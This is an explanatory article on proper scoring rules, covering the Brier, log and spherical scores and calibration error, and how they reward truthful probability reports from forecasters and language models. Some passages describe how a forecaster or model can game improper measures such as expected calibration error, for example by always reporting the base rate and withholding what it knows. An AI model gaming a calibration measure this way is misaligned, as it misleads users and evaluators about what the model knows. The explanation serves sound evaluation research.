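# Proper scoring rules as incentives for truthful probability reports in AI

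## Probability reports and how they are scored

A proper scoring rule is a formula that computes a reward from a forecaster's stated probability and the eventual outcome, so that the forecaster expects the highest reward when it states the probability it actually holds. Meteorologists devised the first such rules to grade forecasts of rain. Economists later used them to elicit people's beliefs, and statisticians use them both to compare forecasts and to fit models, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. AI developers have a similar use for them, because a language model that answers a medical question is more useful if it also says how likely the answer is to be right, provided it states the probability it actually holds.

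### One answer at 70 per cent

Suppose a model has answered a question and assigns a probability of 0.7 to its answer being right. This probability is the model's credence, p. When a user asks how likely the answer is to be right, the number the model states is its report, q, which need not equal p. The model may state 0.7, or 0.95, which sounds more authoritative, or 0.5, which is hard to criticize whether the answer is right or wrong. Someone then checks the answer, and the outcome, y, is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

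A single outcome cannot show whether a probability report was honest. If a model reports 0.7 and its answer is wrong, the report may still have been sincere, because a credence of 0.7 allows for a wrong answer three times in ten. Only a report of exactly 0 or 1 can be contradicted by a single outcome. *The Duality of Entropy/Extropy, and Completion of the Kullback Information Complex* goes further and holds that no probability forecast is ever "wrong", since it merely expresses uncertain opinion in a precise form, though its quality can still be assessed against what happened. A long run of outcomes can show that answers reported at 0.7 are correct less than 70% of the time, but it cannot show whether the forecaster exaggerated its confidence or sincerely overrated its answers.

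A payment rule gets round the difficulty because it does its work before anyone knows the outcome. A scoring rule is a function S(q, y) that gives a reward for report q once y is known. While y is still open, the forecaster can work out what each possible report would earn on average, using its own credence as the weight:

expected score = p × S(q, 1) + (1 − p) × S(q, 0).

The best-known rule is the Brier score, −(q − y)², which Brier (1950), a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. It is the negative of the squared gap between the report q and the outcome y, so 0 is the best possible score and −1 is the worst. Without the minus sign, it is called the Brier loss, and lower is better. Much of the recent literature writes all scores this way. The linear score is cruder. It is the probability that the report gave to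 what happened: q if the answer was right and 1 − q if it was wrong. A model whose credence is 0.7 would score as follows under the two rules.

| Report | Brier score if right | Brier score if wrong | Expected Brier score | Expected linear score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | 0 | −1 | −0.30 | 0.70 |

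A model gets the best expected Brier score by reporting its true probability, but it gets the best expected linear score by claiming certainty. The thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a meteorologist on a linear contract, who does best to announce a 100% chance of rain whenever she believes the chance is above 50%, and 0% whenever she believes it is below. The linear score looks reasonable, which may be why it is still commonly used, according to the review *Forecasting* (2020).

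An honest report does not always score highest, even under the Brier score. If the answer turns out right, the model that claimed certainty gets 0 and the honest one gets −0.09. Honesty gives a higher expected score, but this advantage shows up in actual scores only over many questions.

A scoring rule is proper if, for any credence p, reporting q = p gives the highest expected score. It is strictly proper if no other report does as well. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives both definitions. For example, suppose a rule gives a score of 1 if the report falls on the correct side of one half and 0 otherwise. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 has an expected score of 0.7 from reporting 0.7, but also from reporting 0.51 or 0.99. The rule is proper because no report has a higher expected score than the honest one, but it gives the forecaster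 no reason to prefer the honest report to an exaggerated one on the same side.

The Brier score and the log score are both strictly proper. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened. If a model reports a probability of 0.7 that its answer is right, it scores about −0.36 if the answer is right and −1.20 if it is wrong.

### Many answers together

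The base rate is the share of all cases in a record of reports that turn out true. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, the base rate is 0.7.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and reports 0.7 on every one. It is calibrated, which means that among cases given the report q, a share q turn out true. But its reports do not help a user decide which answers to double-check. Now suppose the model instead reports 0.9 on fifty of the questions, of which it gets 45 right, and 0.5 on the other fifty, of which it gets 25 right. It is still calibrated, and it now also has some discrimination, which means that its reports help separate right answers from wrong ones. The average Brier loss falls from 0.21 to 0.17.

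A model can also discriminate well without being calibrated. If it reports 0.9 on all 70 of its right answers and 0.8 on all 30 of its wrong ones, its reports separate the two groups perfectly, and anyone who knew this pattern could tell which answers were right. But the reports of 0.8 are badly calibrated, since none of those answers is right. The average Brier loss is about 0.20, only slightly better than the 0.21 from always reporting the base rate of 0.7.

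Brier's own data show both properties. Across ten forecasts of rain or no rain, it rained three times. Repeating the base rate of 0.3 would have given a Brier loss of 0.21, while the actual forecasts had a loss of 0.095. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his printed figures are twice these, 0.42 and 0.19.) In a longer series of 85 forecasts, it rained 7% of the time when the stated probability was between 0 and 0.19, and only half the time when it was 0.80 or higher. The forecasters could tell wetter days from drier ones, but their highest probabilities were much too high.

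### The numbers a language model gives

Unlike a weather forecaster, who issues one kind of probability, a language model can supply at least three, and these may differ even for the same claim.

The first comes from the model's internal computation. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. If the question calls for a yes or a no, a researcher can read off the probability of "Yes" directly. Training already applies a proper score to these probabilities, because models learn to predict text by maximum likelihood, which, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, amounts to optimising the log score. But that score measures how well the model predicts the next token in the training text, and the probability that a text continues with "Yes" can differ from the probability that the answer is yes. Longer answers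 bring a further problem, because "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" make the same claim and split the probability between them.

Verbalised confidence is a probability that the model writes out as part of its answer, such as "I am 70% sure." The model generates the number as tokens, so it could write "70" with near certainty or be about equally likely to write several other numbers. A scoring rule compares the stated probability with whether the answer was right, which a person or a program has to judge. Unlike a meteorologist forecasting the weather, the model can influence the outcome, because it also chooses the answer.

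Forecasts of events are closest to Brier's case. For example, a user asks whether a central bank will cut its interest rate before a certain date, the model states a probability, and the outcome becomes known later. Human forecasters have answered questions like this for years on public platforms such as Good Judgment Open, which uses the Brier score, and Metaculus, which uses the log score.

For a person, an incentive is a reason to act, such as the money the meteorologist wants, but for a model in training the word means only that some responses are reinforced more than others. A training program samples responses, scores them and adjusts the model to make responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If reports of 0.7 score higher than reports of 0.9 in a certain kind of case, reports of 0.7 become more common there, whether or not the system wants the score. What a system aims at,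 if anything, is a separate question from what its training rewarded. The meteorologist also weighs the possible payments by her own credence, so a proper score favours honesty from her even when her credence is badly off. Training instead weighs the possible scores by how often the answers are right. If a model's credence is 0.7 in cases where it is right half the time, the reward favours a report of 0.5. Waghmare and Ziegel present both readings of the same inequality, one with the forecaster's belief as the reference and one with the distribution of the data. Training directly rewards accuracy, which amounts to rewarding honesty only if the model's credence changes along with its report.

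### From rain to subjective probability

When Brier proposed his score, weather services had been arguing for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. Forecasters had learned that it was often easier to work out which forecast would score well than to work out the weather. Brier called choosing forecasts this way "hedging" or "playing the system". He proposed that forecasters state probabilities and be graded by squared error, under which a forecaster who gave only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". The Weather Bureau tried the score on experimental six-hour rain forecasts and received some complaints. Brier attributed these partly to misunderstanding and partly to disillusionment, since the score had shown how rarely anyone could forecast rain with much confidence.

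The British statistician I. J. Good introduced the log score in 1952. John McCarthy, the designer of the programming language Lisp, introduced the general concept in 1956, and Waghmare and Ziegel credit him with the first clear statement of what makes a rule proper. McCarthy (1981) later described the set-up in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik. A client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he gave and the weather that followed. The client has to get the weatherman to state "his actual subjective probabilities" and to run the experiments that the client would have wanted, given what they cost the weatherman. McCarthy's solution was, in effect, to sell the weatherman the client's business and add a fair side bet on the weather.

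Hendrickson and Buehler (1971), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasters*, extended McCarthy's mathematical description of all proper rules. In the same year, the statistician Leonard Savage gave the idea a philosophical use. A given forecaster would report the same number under every strictly proper rule, so the number does not depend on the particular payment scheme. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) explains that a person's subjective probability can therefore be defined as the number such a scheme would elicit, without any appeal to observed frequencies.

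### What the guarantee assumes

McCarthy's paper also contained an explicit assumption that most later work left unspoken, namely that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the event. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) quote it in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, a study of what happens when it is false. Rain satisfies it without any effort on the forecaster's part. It is one of several conditions that have to hold before "proper" implies that the honest report pays best:

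- The forecaster has a definite credence and maximises its expected score. Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025), in *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, point out that ordinary proper scores have no room for someone who can say only that the chance of rain lies between 50% and 70%. Carvalho (2015), in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*, adds that the rules take the forecaster to be neutral about risk. A person who dislikes risk can do better under the Brier score by shading the report towards one half, where the two possible payments lie closer together.
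- The reward is the score itself, an absolute amount. A prize for beating other forecasters is a different function of the report, and the definition promises nothing about it.
- Someone always observes the outcome, so that every report gets its score.
- The grader records the outcome correctly. If not, the best report is the probability that the grader will mark the answer right.
- The question has an answer that somebody can check. Without a y there is nothing to put into S(q, y).
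- The forecaster gains nothing from its report apart from the score. An adviser who profits when clients feel confident may accept a worse score in exchange.
- The forecaster cannot influence the outcome, either through the report or in any other way.

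## Why log and Brier scores reward the actual credence

When those conditions hold, a few lines of algebra show that a forecaster gets its best expected Brier or log score by reporting its actual credence. The same algebra shows how much worse its expected score is if it reports anything else.

### The Brier score

Suppose a forecaster has credence p in a claim and reports q. With probability p the claim turns out true and the Brier loss is (1 − q)². With probability 1 − p it turns out false and the loss is q². The expected loss is

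p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying this out, the two terms in pq² cancel, which leaves

p − 2pq + q².

Adding and subtracting p² splits the result into two parts:

expected loss = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The first part, p(1 − p), is the variance of the outcome. It depends only on the credence, so the forecaster cannot change it by choosing a different report. The second part, (q − p)², is the penalty for misreporting. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. With a credence of 0.7, the first part is 0.21. Reporting 0.5 or 0.9 adds 0.04, and reporting 1 adds 0.09.

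If a forecaster raises its report q by a small amount e, its Brier loss falls by about 2(1 − q)e if the claim is true and rises by about 2qe if it is false. With credence p in the claim, the forecaster expects its loss to fall by about 2(p − q)e. Raising the report therefore reduces the expected loss when q is below p, and lowering the report reduces it when q is above p. The expected gain from raising the report shrinks as q rises, because each further increase reduces the loss by less if the claim is true and adds more to it if the claim is false.

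### The log score

Under the log score, the forecaster expects

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

Under the log score, raising a report q by a small amount e gains about e/q if the claim is true and loses about e/(1 − q) if it is false. If the actual credence is p, the expected gain is about e(p − q) / (q(1 − q)). This is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above p, so the best report is p.

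To find the cost of misreporting, subtract the expected score of reporting q from the expected score of reporting p:

p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. At a credence of 0.7, the honest report has an expected log score of −0.611. Reporting 0.9 instead lowers the expected score by about 0.154, to −0.765, while reporting 0.5 lowers it by only 0.082. Reporting 1 lowers it to minus infinity, because there is a 30% chance that the event doesn't happen and the report scores minus infinity.

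With a credence of 0.7, reporting either 0.5 or 0.9 instead adds 0.04 to the expected Brier penalty. Under the log score, reporting 0.9 adds nearly twice as much as reporting 0.5. The log score's added penalty also changes when credence and report are swapped. Reporting 0.9 with a credence of 0.7 adds 0.154, but reporting 0.7 with a credence of 0.9 adds 0.116. Gneiting and Raftery recount Savage's proof that, for yes-or-no questions, only squared distance gives a proper score whose added penalty stays the same after such a swap.

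### Why absolute error fails

Absolute error, |q − y|, looks at least as natural as squared error. It is one minus the linear score, so it has the same flaw. A forecaster with credence p has an expected loss of

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q.

The expected loss is a straight-line function of the report q, so its lowest point is always at one end. With a credence of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is 0.42 for the honest report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1. Moving the report towards 1 by an amount e lowers the loss by e if the claim is true and raises it by e if the claim is false, wherever the report starts, so if one such move lowers the expected loss, every further move does too.

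Absolute error is appealing partly because people confuse the gap between the report q and the credence p with the gap between the report and the outcome y. If a grader could see the forecaster's credence, a penalty of |q − p| would work, since an honest report would bring it to zero. But the grader sees only whether the claim was true, and the average of |q − y| is not |q − p|. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) make this distinction in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* and conclude that absolute error identifies the more likely outcome but not its probability.

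Among losses of the form |q − y| raised to a power, where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, only the square is proper. With a power of 1.5, a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 minimizes expected loss by reporting about 0.84. With a power of 3, the best report is about 0.60. In general, powers below 2 reward reports that are more extreme than the credence, while powers above 2 reward reports closer to 0.5.

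Developers of language models still use absolute differences. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent proposal that penalises the absolute difference between a model's stated confidence and a smoothed measure of its accuracy, and points out that this reward is not proper, so it does not necessarily encourage calibration.

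### Every proper score comes from a convex curve

The Brier and log scores belong to an infinite family of proper scoring rules, and the same kind of graph describes all of them. The horizontal axis is the credence p, and the vertical axis is the expected score. A fixed report, say 0.9, earns one score if the claim is true and another if it is false. Its expected score is the average of those two scores, weighted by p and 1 − p, so its graph is a straight line from the score for a false claim at p = 0 to the score for a true claim at p = 1. Each possible report has its own line, so choosing a report means choosing a line.

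Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster with credence p. If the rule is proper, no line is higher than G at any p, because no report does better than the honest one. The line for report q touches G at p = q, where that report is honest. So G is the upper edge of these straight lines. Such an edge is always convex (it curves upwards or stays straight), and each report's line is a tangent to it.

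The argument also works in reverse. Draw any convex curve G and, for each report q, draw the tangent at q. Then pay the forecaster the heights of that tangent at the two ends of the graph:

S(q, 1) = G(q) + (1 − q)G′(q)

S(q, 0) = G(q) − qG′(q)

Here G′(q) is the slope of the curve at q. A convex curve never falls below its tangents, so no report scores higher on average than the honest one. A misreport lowers the expected score by the vertical gap at p between the curve and the tangent drawn at q.

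For the Brier score, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which is zero at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. At q = 0.9, the curve is at −0.09 and its slope is 0.8. The tangent there reaches −0.01 at p = 1 and −0.81 at p = 0, which are the two Brier scores for a report of 0.9. At p = 0.7, the tangent is at −0.25 and the curve is at −0.21, so the gap is the same 0.04 as before. For the log score, G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is the negative of Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty.

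McCarthy and Savage developed this description for questions with a finite number of possible outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery made it rigorous and proved a version for almost any kind of forecast, including forecasts of a continuous quantity such as tomorrow's temperature. They showed that, apart from some technical conditions on infinite scores, a rule is proper exactly when it comes from a convex function G. The rule is strictly proper if G has no straight stretches. Where G is straight, several reports share one tangent and get the same score. For example, the rule that gives 1 for a report on the correct side of one half has a V-shaped G, and all reports above one half lie on the same arm.

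The picture also shows how to fix the linear score. An honest forecaster's expected linear score is p² + (1 − p)², which is convex. But the line for each report crosses this curve rather than being tangent to it, so unless the credence is 0, one half or 1, some other report has a higher expected score. If we keep the curve but replace the lines with its tangents, a report of q scores 1 − 2(1 − q)² if the claim is true and 1 − 2q² if it is false. This is twice the Brier score, plus one.

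A proper score remains proper if we multiply it by a positive constant or add an amount that depends only on the outcome. Dividing it by something that depends on the outcome can make it improper. Meteorologists often report skill scores, which compare a forecaster's loss with that of a reference forecast such as the base rate. Suppose the base rate of rain is 0.3 and we divide a single forecast's Brier loss by the base rate's loss. The divisor is 0.49 if it rains and 0.09 if it stays dry, so mistakes on dry days count more than five times as heavily. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 in rain then does best to report 0.3. In practice, skill scores divide the forecaster's average loss over many forecasts by the reference's average loss. Gneiting and Raftery note that these scores are still generally improper, although for the Brier score the advantage of misreporting becomes negligible as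 the number of independent forecasts grows.

### A report as a set of bets

Every proper score can also be built from simple bets, which makes it easier to see how the scores differ. Each bet has a threshold t between 0 and 1, and it pays 1 − t if a claim is true and loses t if it is false. A forecaster with credence p expects to gain p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t, so it should accept the bet if p is above t and decline if p is below t. With a credence of 0.7, it expects to gain 0.10 from a bet at threshold 0.6 and to lose 0.10 from a bet at threshold 0.8.

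Now suppose a bookmaker offers one such bet at every threshold, and reporting q commits the forecaster to accepting every bet with a threshold below q and declining the rest. If a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 reports 0.9, it accepts the bets between 0.7 and 0.9 and expects to lose on each. If it reports 0.5, it declines the bets between 0.5 and 0.7, even though it would expect to gain on each. The forecaster accepts all the good bets and none of the bad ones only if it reports 0.7.

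The stakes can vary by threshold. Let w(t) be the weight on the bet at threshold t. The forecaster's total winnings form a proper score if the weights are never negative and keep the expected totals finite, and a strictly proper one if every interval of thresholds also has some weight. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, apart from an extra 1 when the claim is true, which does not affect the best report. Misreporting then lowers the expected score by (q − p)², twice the area of a triangle whose base and height both equal the gap between p and q. The log score comes from the weight 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches 0 or 1.

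The most general form of this description goes back to *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (Schervish, 1989), which compared forecasters using simple problems with two possible decisions. The bets can stand for the decisions of people who use the forecasts. A doctor might treat a serious disease even if its probability is only 10%, because missing it would be much worse than treating a healthy patient. A surgeon considering a risky operation might want 90%. Each has a threshold for acting, and a proper score adds up how well the forecast would have served people at every threshold, with some thresholds counting more than others.

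Tan and colleagues build rewards for language models in a similar way. They start from a quiz in which a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) and declining to answer scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. A weighted sum of these scores over many thresholds gives a proper reward for stated confidence.

Buja and colleagues used the weights to define what they call the beta family, a set of proper scores with two adjustable numbers, α and β:

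w(t) = t^(α − 1) × (1 − t)^(β − 1).

Setting α and β both to 1 gives the Brier score, up to a constant factor, and setting both to 0 gives the log score. Increasing them together concentrates the weight w around one half, and in the limit the score depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls. If α and β differ, more of the weight falls on one side of one half. For positive values, the average threshold, weighted by w, is α/(α + β). With α = 2 and β = 8 this is 0.2, so the score is most sensitive to errors among low probabilities, which might suit forecasts of rare events.

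A score can be strictly proper in theory but barely distinguish between some reports in practice. In *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, Merkle and Steyvers consider the member of the family with α = 30 and β = 90, which puts nearly all of its weight close to 0.25. A forecaster who always reported 0.5 would get almost the same score as one who always reported 0.85, because the rule puts hardly any weight on the bets between 0.5 and 0.85. They call such a rule "practically non-strict".

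A forecaster's best report is the same under every strictly proper score, but the choice of score can change how forecasters rank. Merkle and Steyvers compared ten people who forecast the same 21 world events on a public website. The forecaster who ranked third under the Brier score had made extreme forecasts, some of which were wrong, and ranked last under the log score. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15. The winner under a beta score that emphasised high probabilities had ranked sixth under the Brier score. This is a small sample, but more data would not necessarily remove the disagreement. Waghmare and Ziegel explain that an ideal forecaster ranks first under every proper score in the long run, but the order of two imperfect forecasters can depend on the score even with unlimited data.

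### Reports near 0 and 1

The differences are largest for forecasters who are nearly certain. Researchers often use the spherical score alongside the Brier and log scores. It divides the probability that the report gave to what happened by √(q² + (1 − q)²). The numerator alone is the linear score, and the division makes it strictly proper.

| | Brier | Log | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range of scores | −1 to 0 | minus infinity to 0 | 0 to 1 |
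| Score for a report of 0.99 if the claim is false | −0.980 | −4.61 | 0.010 |
| Score for a report of 0.999 if the claim is false | −0.998 | −6.91 | 0.001 |
| Expected cost of reporting 0.999 with a credence of 0.99 | 0.00008 | 0.014 | 0.00004 |

Someone who relies on an answer may care a great deal whether its chance of error is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, but this difference barely affects the Brier and spherical scores. If an AI puts the chance at 1 in 100 but reports 1 in 1,000, the log score penalizes it over 170 times as heavily as the Brier score does. This is because the scores weight the bets differently. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and the spherical score gives nearly three times as much weight to thresholds near one half as to those near 0 or 1. The log score's weight rises from 4 at one half to about 101 at 0.01 or 0.99.

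Because of this sensitivity, a forecaster that reports 1 for a claim that turns out false gets a log score of minus infinity, and no number of later good forecasts can raise its average. Merkle and Steyvers note that researchers disagree about whether this is a strength or a weakness. Some defend the infinite penalty because the log score matches the preferences of a gambler who values each doubling of wealth equally, for whom losing everything is infinitely bad.

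Developers who train models on the log score usually need to avoid infinite penalties. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) limited reports to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst possible score was about −6.9. With that limit the score is still proper, but it is no longer strictly proper at the extremes, because a model with a credence of 0.9999 would get the same score for reporting 0.999 as for reporting 1. Turtel and colleagues trained copies of one language model on five proper scores, including the log, Brier and spherical scores, and the resulting models differed in calibration and in how they used the probability scale.

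With more than two possible outcomes, the two scores also differ in how they treat the probabilities given to outcomes that didn't happen. Suppose two forecasters both give 0.6 to the candidate who wins an election. One gives the remaining 0.4 to a single rival, and the other splits it evenly between two rivals. The log score treats them equally because it depends only on the probability given to the winner. The Brier score in its original form, which adds up the squared errors for all the candidates, gives the first forecaster a loss of 0.32 and the second a loss of 0.24. José Bernardo argued in 1979 that only the probability of what actually happened should count, and he showed that, under some regularity conditions, the log score is essentially the only proper score with this property. Gneiting and Raftery consider his argument debatable and note that atmospheric scientists have preferred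 scores that give credit for being close. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, for example, a forecast that put most of its probability on 19 seems better than one that put it on 5.

### Small misreports cost very little

Under the Brier score, a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 that reports 0.8 has an average penalty 0.01 higher than if it had reported 0.7. If it reports 0.71, the average penalty is only 0.0001 higher. The increase is the square of the difference between the report and the credence.

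This is a general feature of smooth proper scores. The expected score reaches its peak at the honest report, and a smooth curve is nearly flat around its peak. Buja and colleagues derive an approximation for small misreports:

cost ≈ ½ × w(p) × (q − p)².

A forecaster with credence p that reports a slightly higher q accepts only a few bad bets, each only slightly bad, so its expected penalty is small. The penalty is approximately w(p)(q − p)²/2, where w(p) is the weight on the bet at threshold p. For the Brier score, which has a weight of 2, this formula is exact. For the log score it gives (q − p)²/(2p(1 − p)), so reporting 0.71 at a credence of 0.7 carries a penalty of about 0.00024. Choosing a different score changes the size of the penalty, but for small exaggerations it stays roughly proportional to (q − p)².

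Small misreports are hard to detect from scores. Suppose a forecaster answers many independent questions, each with a true probability of 0.7, and we compare its average Brier score with the score honest reports would have earned. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error after 84 questions if the forecaster always reports 0.9, but only after 33,600 if it always reports 0.71. A proper score therefore gives a strong incentive against large misreports but a very weak one against small ones. Even a modest outside reward for reporting a higher number can outweigh the incentive against small misreports.

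### An honest report can still be badly informed

Under a proper score, a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its actual credence, even if that credence is badly off, but the honest report can still score poorly. If a forecaster gives each of a set of claims a credence of 0.7 and only half are true, it expects an average Brier loss of 0.21 but gets 0.29. Reporting 0.5 would have given a loss of 0.25.

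The best report also depends on what the forecaster knows. Waghmare and Ziegel present a theorem that the probability of the outcome given the available information optimises a proper score. Someone who knows only that it rains on 30% of April days does best to report 0.3 every day, even if a weather map would have allowed much sharper forecasts.

A strictly proper score gives a forecaster some reward for gathering information. Suppose a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 can do an hour's research, which it expects to move its credence to 0.9 or 0.5 with equal probability. Without the research, its expected Brier loss is 0.21. With it, the expected loss is the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17. The gain of 0.04 comes from the convexity of G, since the average height of a convex curve at two points is at least its height at their midpoint. Gneiting and Raftery accordingly describe scoring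 rules as encouraging careful assessments as well as honest ones.

But how much they encourage research depends on the stakes. If the forecaster would rather lose more than 0.04 of Brier score than do the hour of research, its best plan is to skip the work and honestly report 0.7. Under the log score, the same research is worth about 0.10. Multiplying either score by ten would make the research worth ten times as much without changing the best report. McCarthy's plan to sell the weatherman the client's business addressed this problem by giving him the full value of a better forecast, so he would have reason to run any experiment that was worth more than it cost.

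## Why calibration error is not a proper score

A forecaster can get a poor Brier or log score because its stated probabilities were miscalibrated or because it knew little about the questions. People who evaluate language models often want to isolate the first cause, so they measure calibration separately. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls expected calibration error (ECE) the most common calibration metric. ECE is easy to interpret, but a forecaster can often lower its ECE by withholding what it knows.

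### Computing ECE

To compute ECE, an evaluator sorts the reports into bins, for example ten intervals of equal width between 0 and 1. In each bin, the evaluator compares the average report with the share of claims that turned out true. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of reports in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |q_m − f_m|.

Here N is the total number of reports, n_m is the number in bin m, q_m is their average, and f_m is the share of them that turned out true. In the unbinned version, each distinct report has its own bin.

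The model from earlier reports 0.9 on its 70 right answers and 0.8 on its 30 wrong ones. Its confidence differs from its accuracy by 0.1 in the first group and 0.8 in the second, so its ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31. A model that also gets 70 of 100 answers right but reports 0.7 every time has an ECE of 0. The second model's ECE is much better, even though only the first model's reports separate right answers from wrong ones and the first model has a slightly lower Brier loss.

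The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Suppose a model reports 0.61 on fifty questions and gets 40 of them right, then reports 0.69 on another fifty and gets 25 right. With ten equal bins, all the reports fall between 0.6 and 0.7. Their average is 0.65, and 65% of the answers are right, so the ECE is 0. With twenty equal bins, the two groups fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 0.19 between the reported probability and the share of right answers, so the ECE is 0.19. *Rethinking Evaluation Metric for Probability Estimation Models Using Esports Data* (2023) warns that changing the number of bins can change which of several models looks best calibrated.

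### The base-rate dodge

ECE does not have the form S(q, y), because the error that one report adds depends on the other reports in its bin. But we can still apply the idea of a "proper" score to a whole record of reports by asking whether honesty gives the lowest expected ECE, and whether any other way of reporting gives one equally low.

Suppose a forecaster faces a very large number of questions. Half of them have a probability of 0.9 and half have a probability of 0.1, and the forecaster knows which are which. If it reports these probabilities, 90% of the first group and 10% of the second turn out true, so its ECE is 0. If it reports 0.5 on every question, half of them turn out true, so its ECE is again 0. The Brier loss is 0.09 for the honest reports and 0.25 for the constant report of 0.5.

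With unlimited data, then, a forecaster who always reports the base rate and knows nothing else about the questions gets the same calibration error as an honest one. *JUCAL* (2026) makes the same point about image and text classifiers, which can reach an ECE of zero while ignoring their input. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that people can exploit this to win competitions and benchmarks.

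The algebra of the Brier loss shows what ECE leaves out. Take all the cases in which a forecaster reported q, and suppose a share f of them turned out true. Their average Brier loss is

f(1 − f) + (q − f)²,

by the same algebra as in the previous section. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, describe forecasting as sorting days into bins and then writing a label on each bin. In those terms, f(1 − f) depends only on the sorting. It is small if nearly all the days in a bin were wet or nearly all were dry. The other part, (q − f)², depends on how far the label is from the truth about the bin.

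The sorting part can be split once more. If b is the base rate, the average of f(1 − f) over all the bins is b(1 − b) minus the average of (f − b)². This gives

Brier loss = average of (q − f)² − average of (f − b)² + b(1 − b),

where larger bins count for more. The meteorologist Allan Murphy published this three-part formula in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973). The first term measures miscalibration. The second measures discrimination, and it has a minus sign because a forecaster whose bins differ more from the base rate has a lower loss. The third is the uncertainty in the events themselves, which no forecaster can reduce.

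ECE averages |q − f|, so it measures the same thing as the first term, but with absolute instead of squared gaps. It has no counterpart to the second term. The table applies both measures to the questions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1.

| Reports on the two groups | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0 |
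| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The forecaster that reports 0.6 and 0.4 is very underconfident and has the worst ECE of the four, but its Brier loss is well below that of the constant 0.5. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* shows that other proper scores decompose in the same way. For the log score, the miscalibration term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the frequency f and the report q.

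### Honest reports can score strictly worse

Real evaluations use a limited number of questions, and honest reports then usually score worse than some dishonest alternative instead of tying with it. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example with two questions, whose true probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. The unbinned ECE for each of the four possible pairs of outcomes is as follows.

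| Outcomes | Chance | ECE of reporting 0.25 and 0.75 | ECE of reporting 0.5 twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First false, second true | 9/16 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Both false | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both true | 3/16 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First true, second false | 1/16 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Expected value | | 0.375 | 0.1875 |

The honest forecaster's expected ECE is twice that of the constant, although its expected Brier loss is lower, at 0.1875 against 0.25.

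This happens because the honest forecaster made two different reports. Each report has its own bin, and the observed frequency in a bin with one case can only be 0 or 1. Whenever all the reports differ, unbinned ECE is the average of |q − y|, the absolute error, which is improper for the reasons given in the previous section.

Answering more questions does not reduce an honest forecaster's expected ECE if its reports remain distinct. In another example from Hartline and colleagues, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster almost never gives the same number twice, so each report is compared with a single outcome, 0 or 1, and misses it by at least 1/3. Its ECE is therefore at least 1/3 however many questions it answers, and averages about 0.48. A forecaster that always reports 0.5 has an expected ECE of about 0.04 after 100 questions and 0.004 after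 10,000. Even always reporting 0.51, which is miscalibrated, gives a far lower ECE than reporting honestly.

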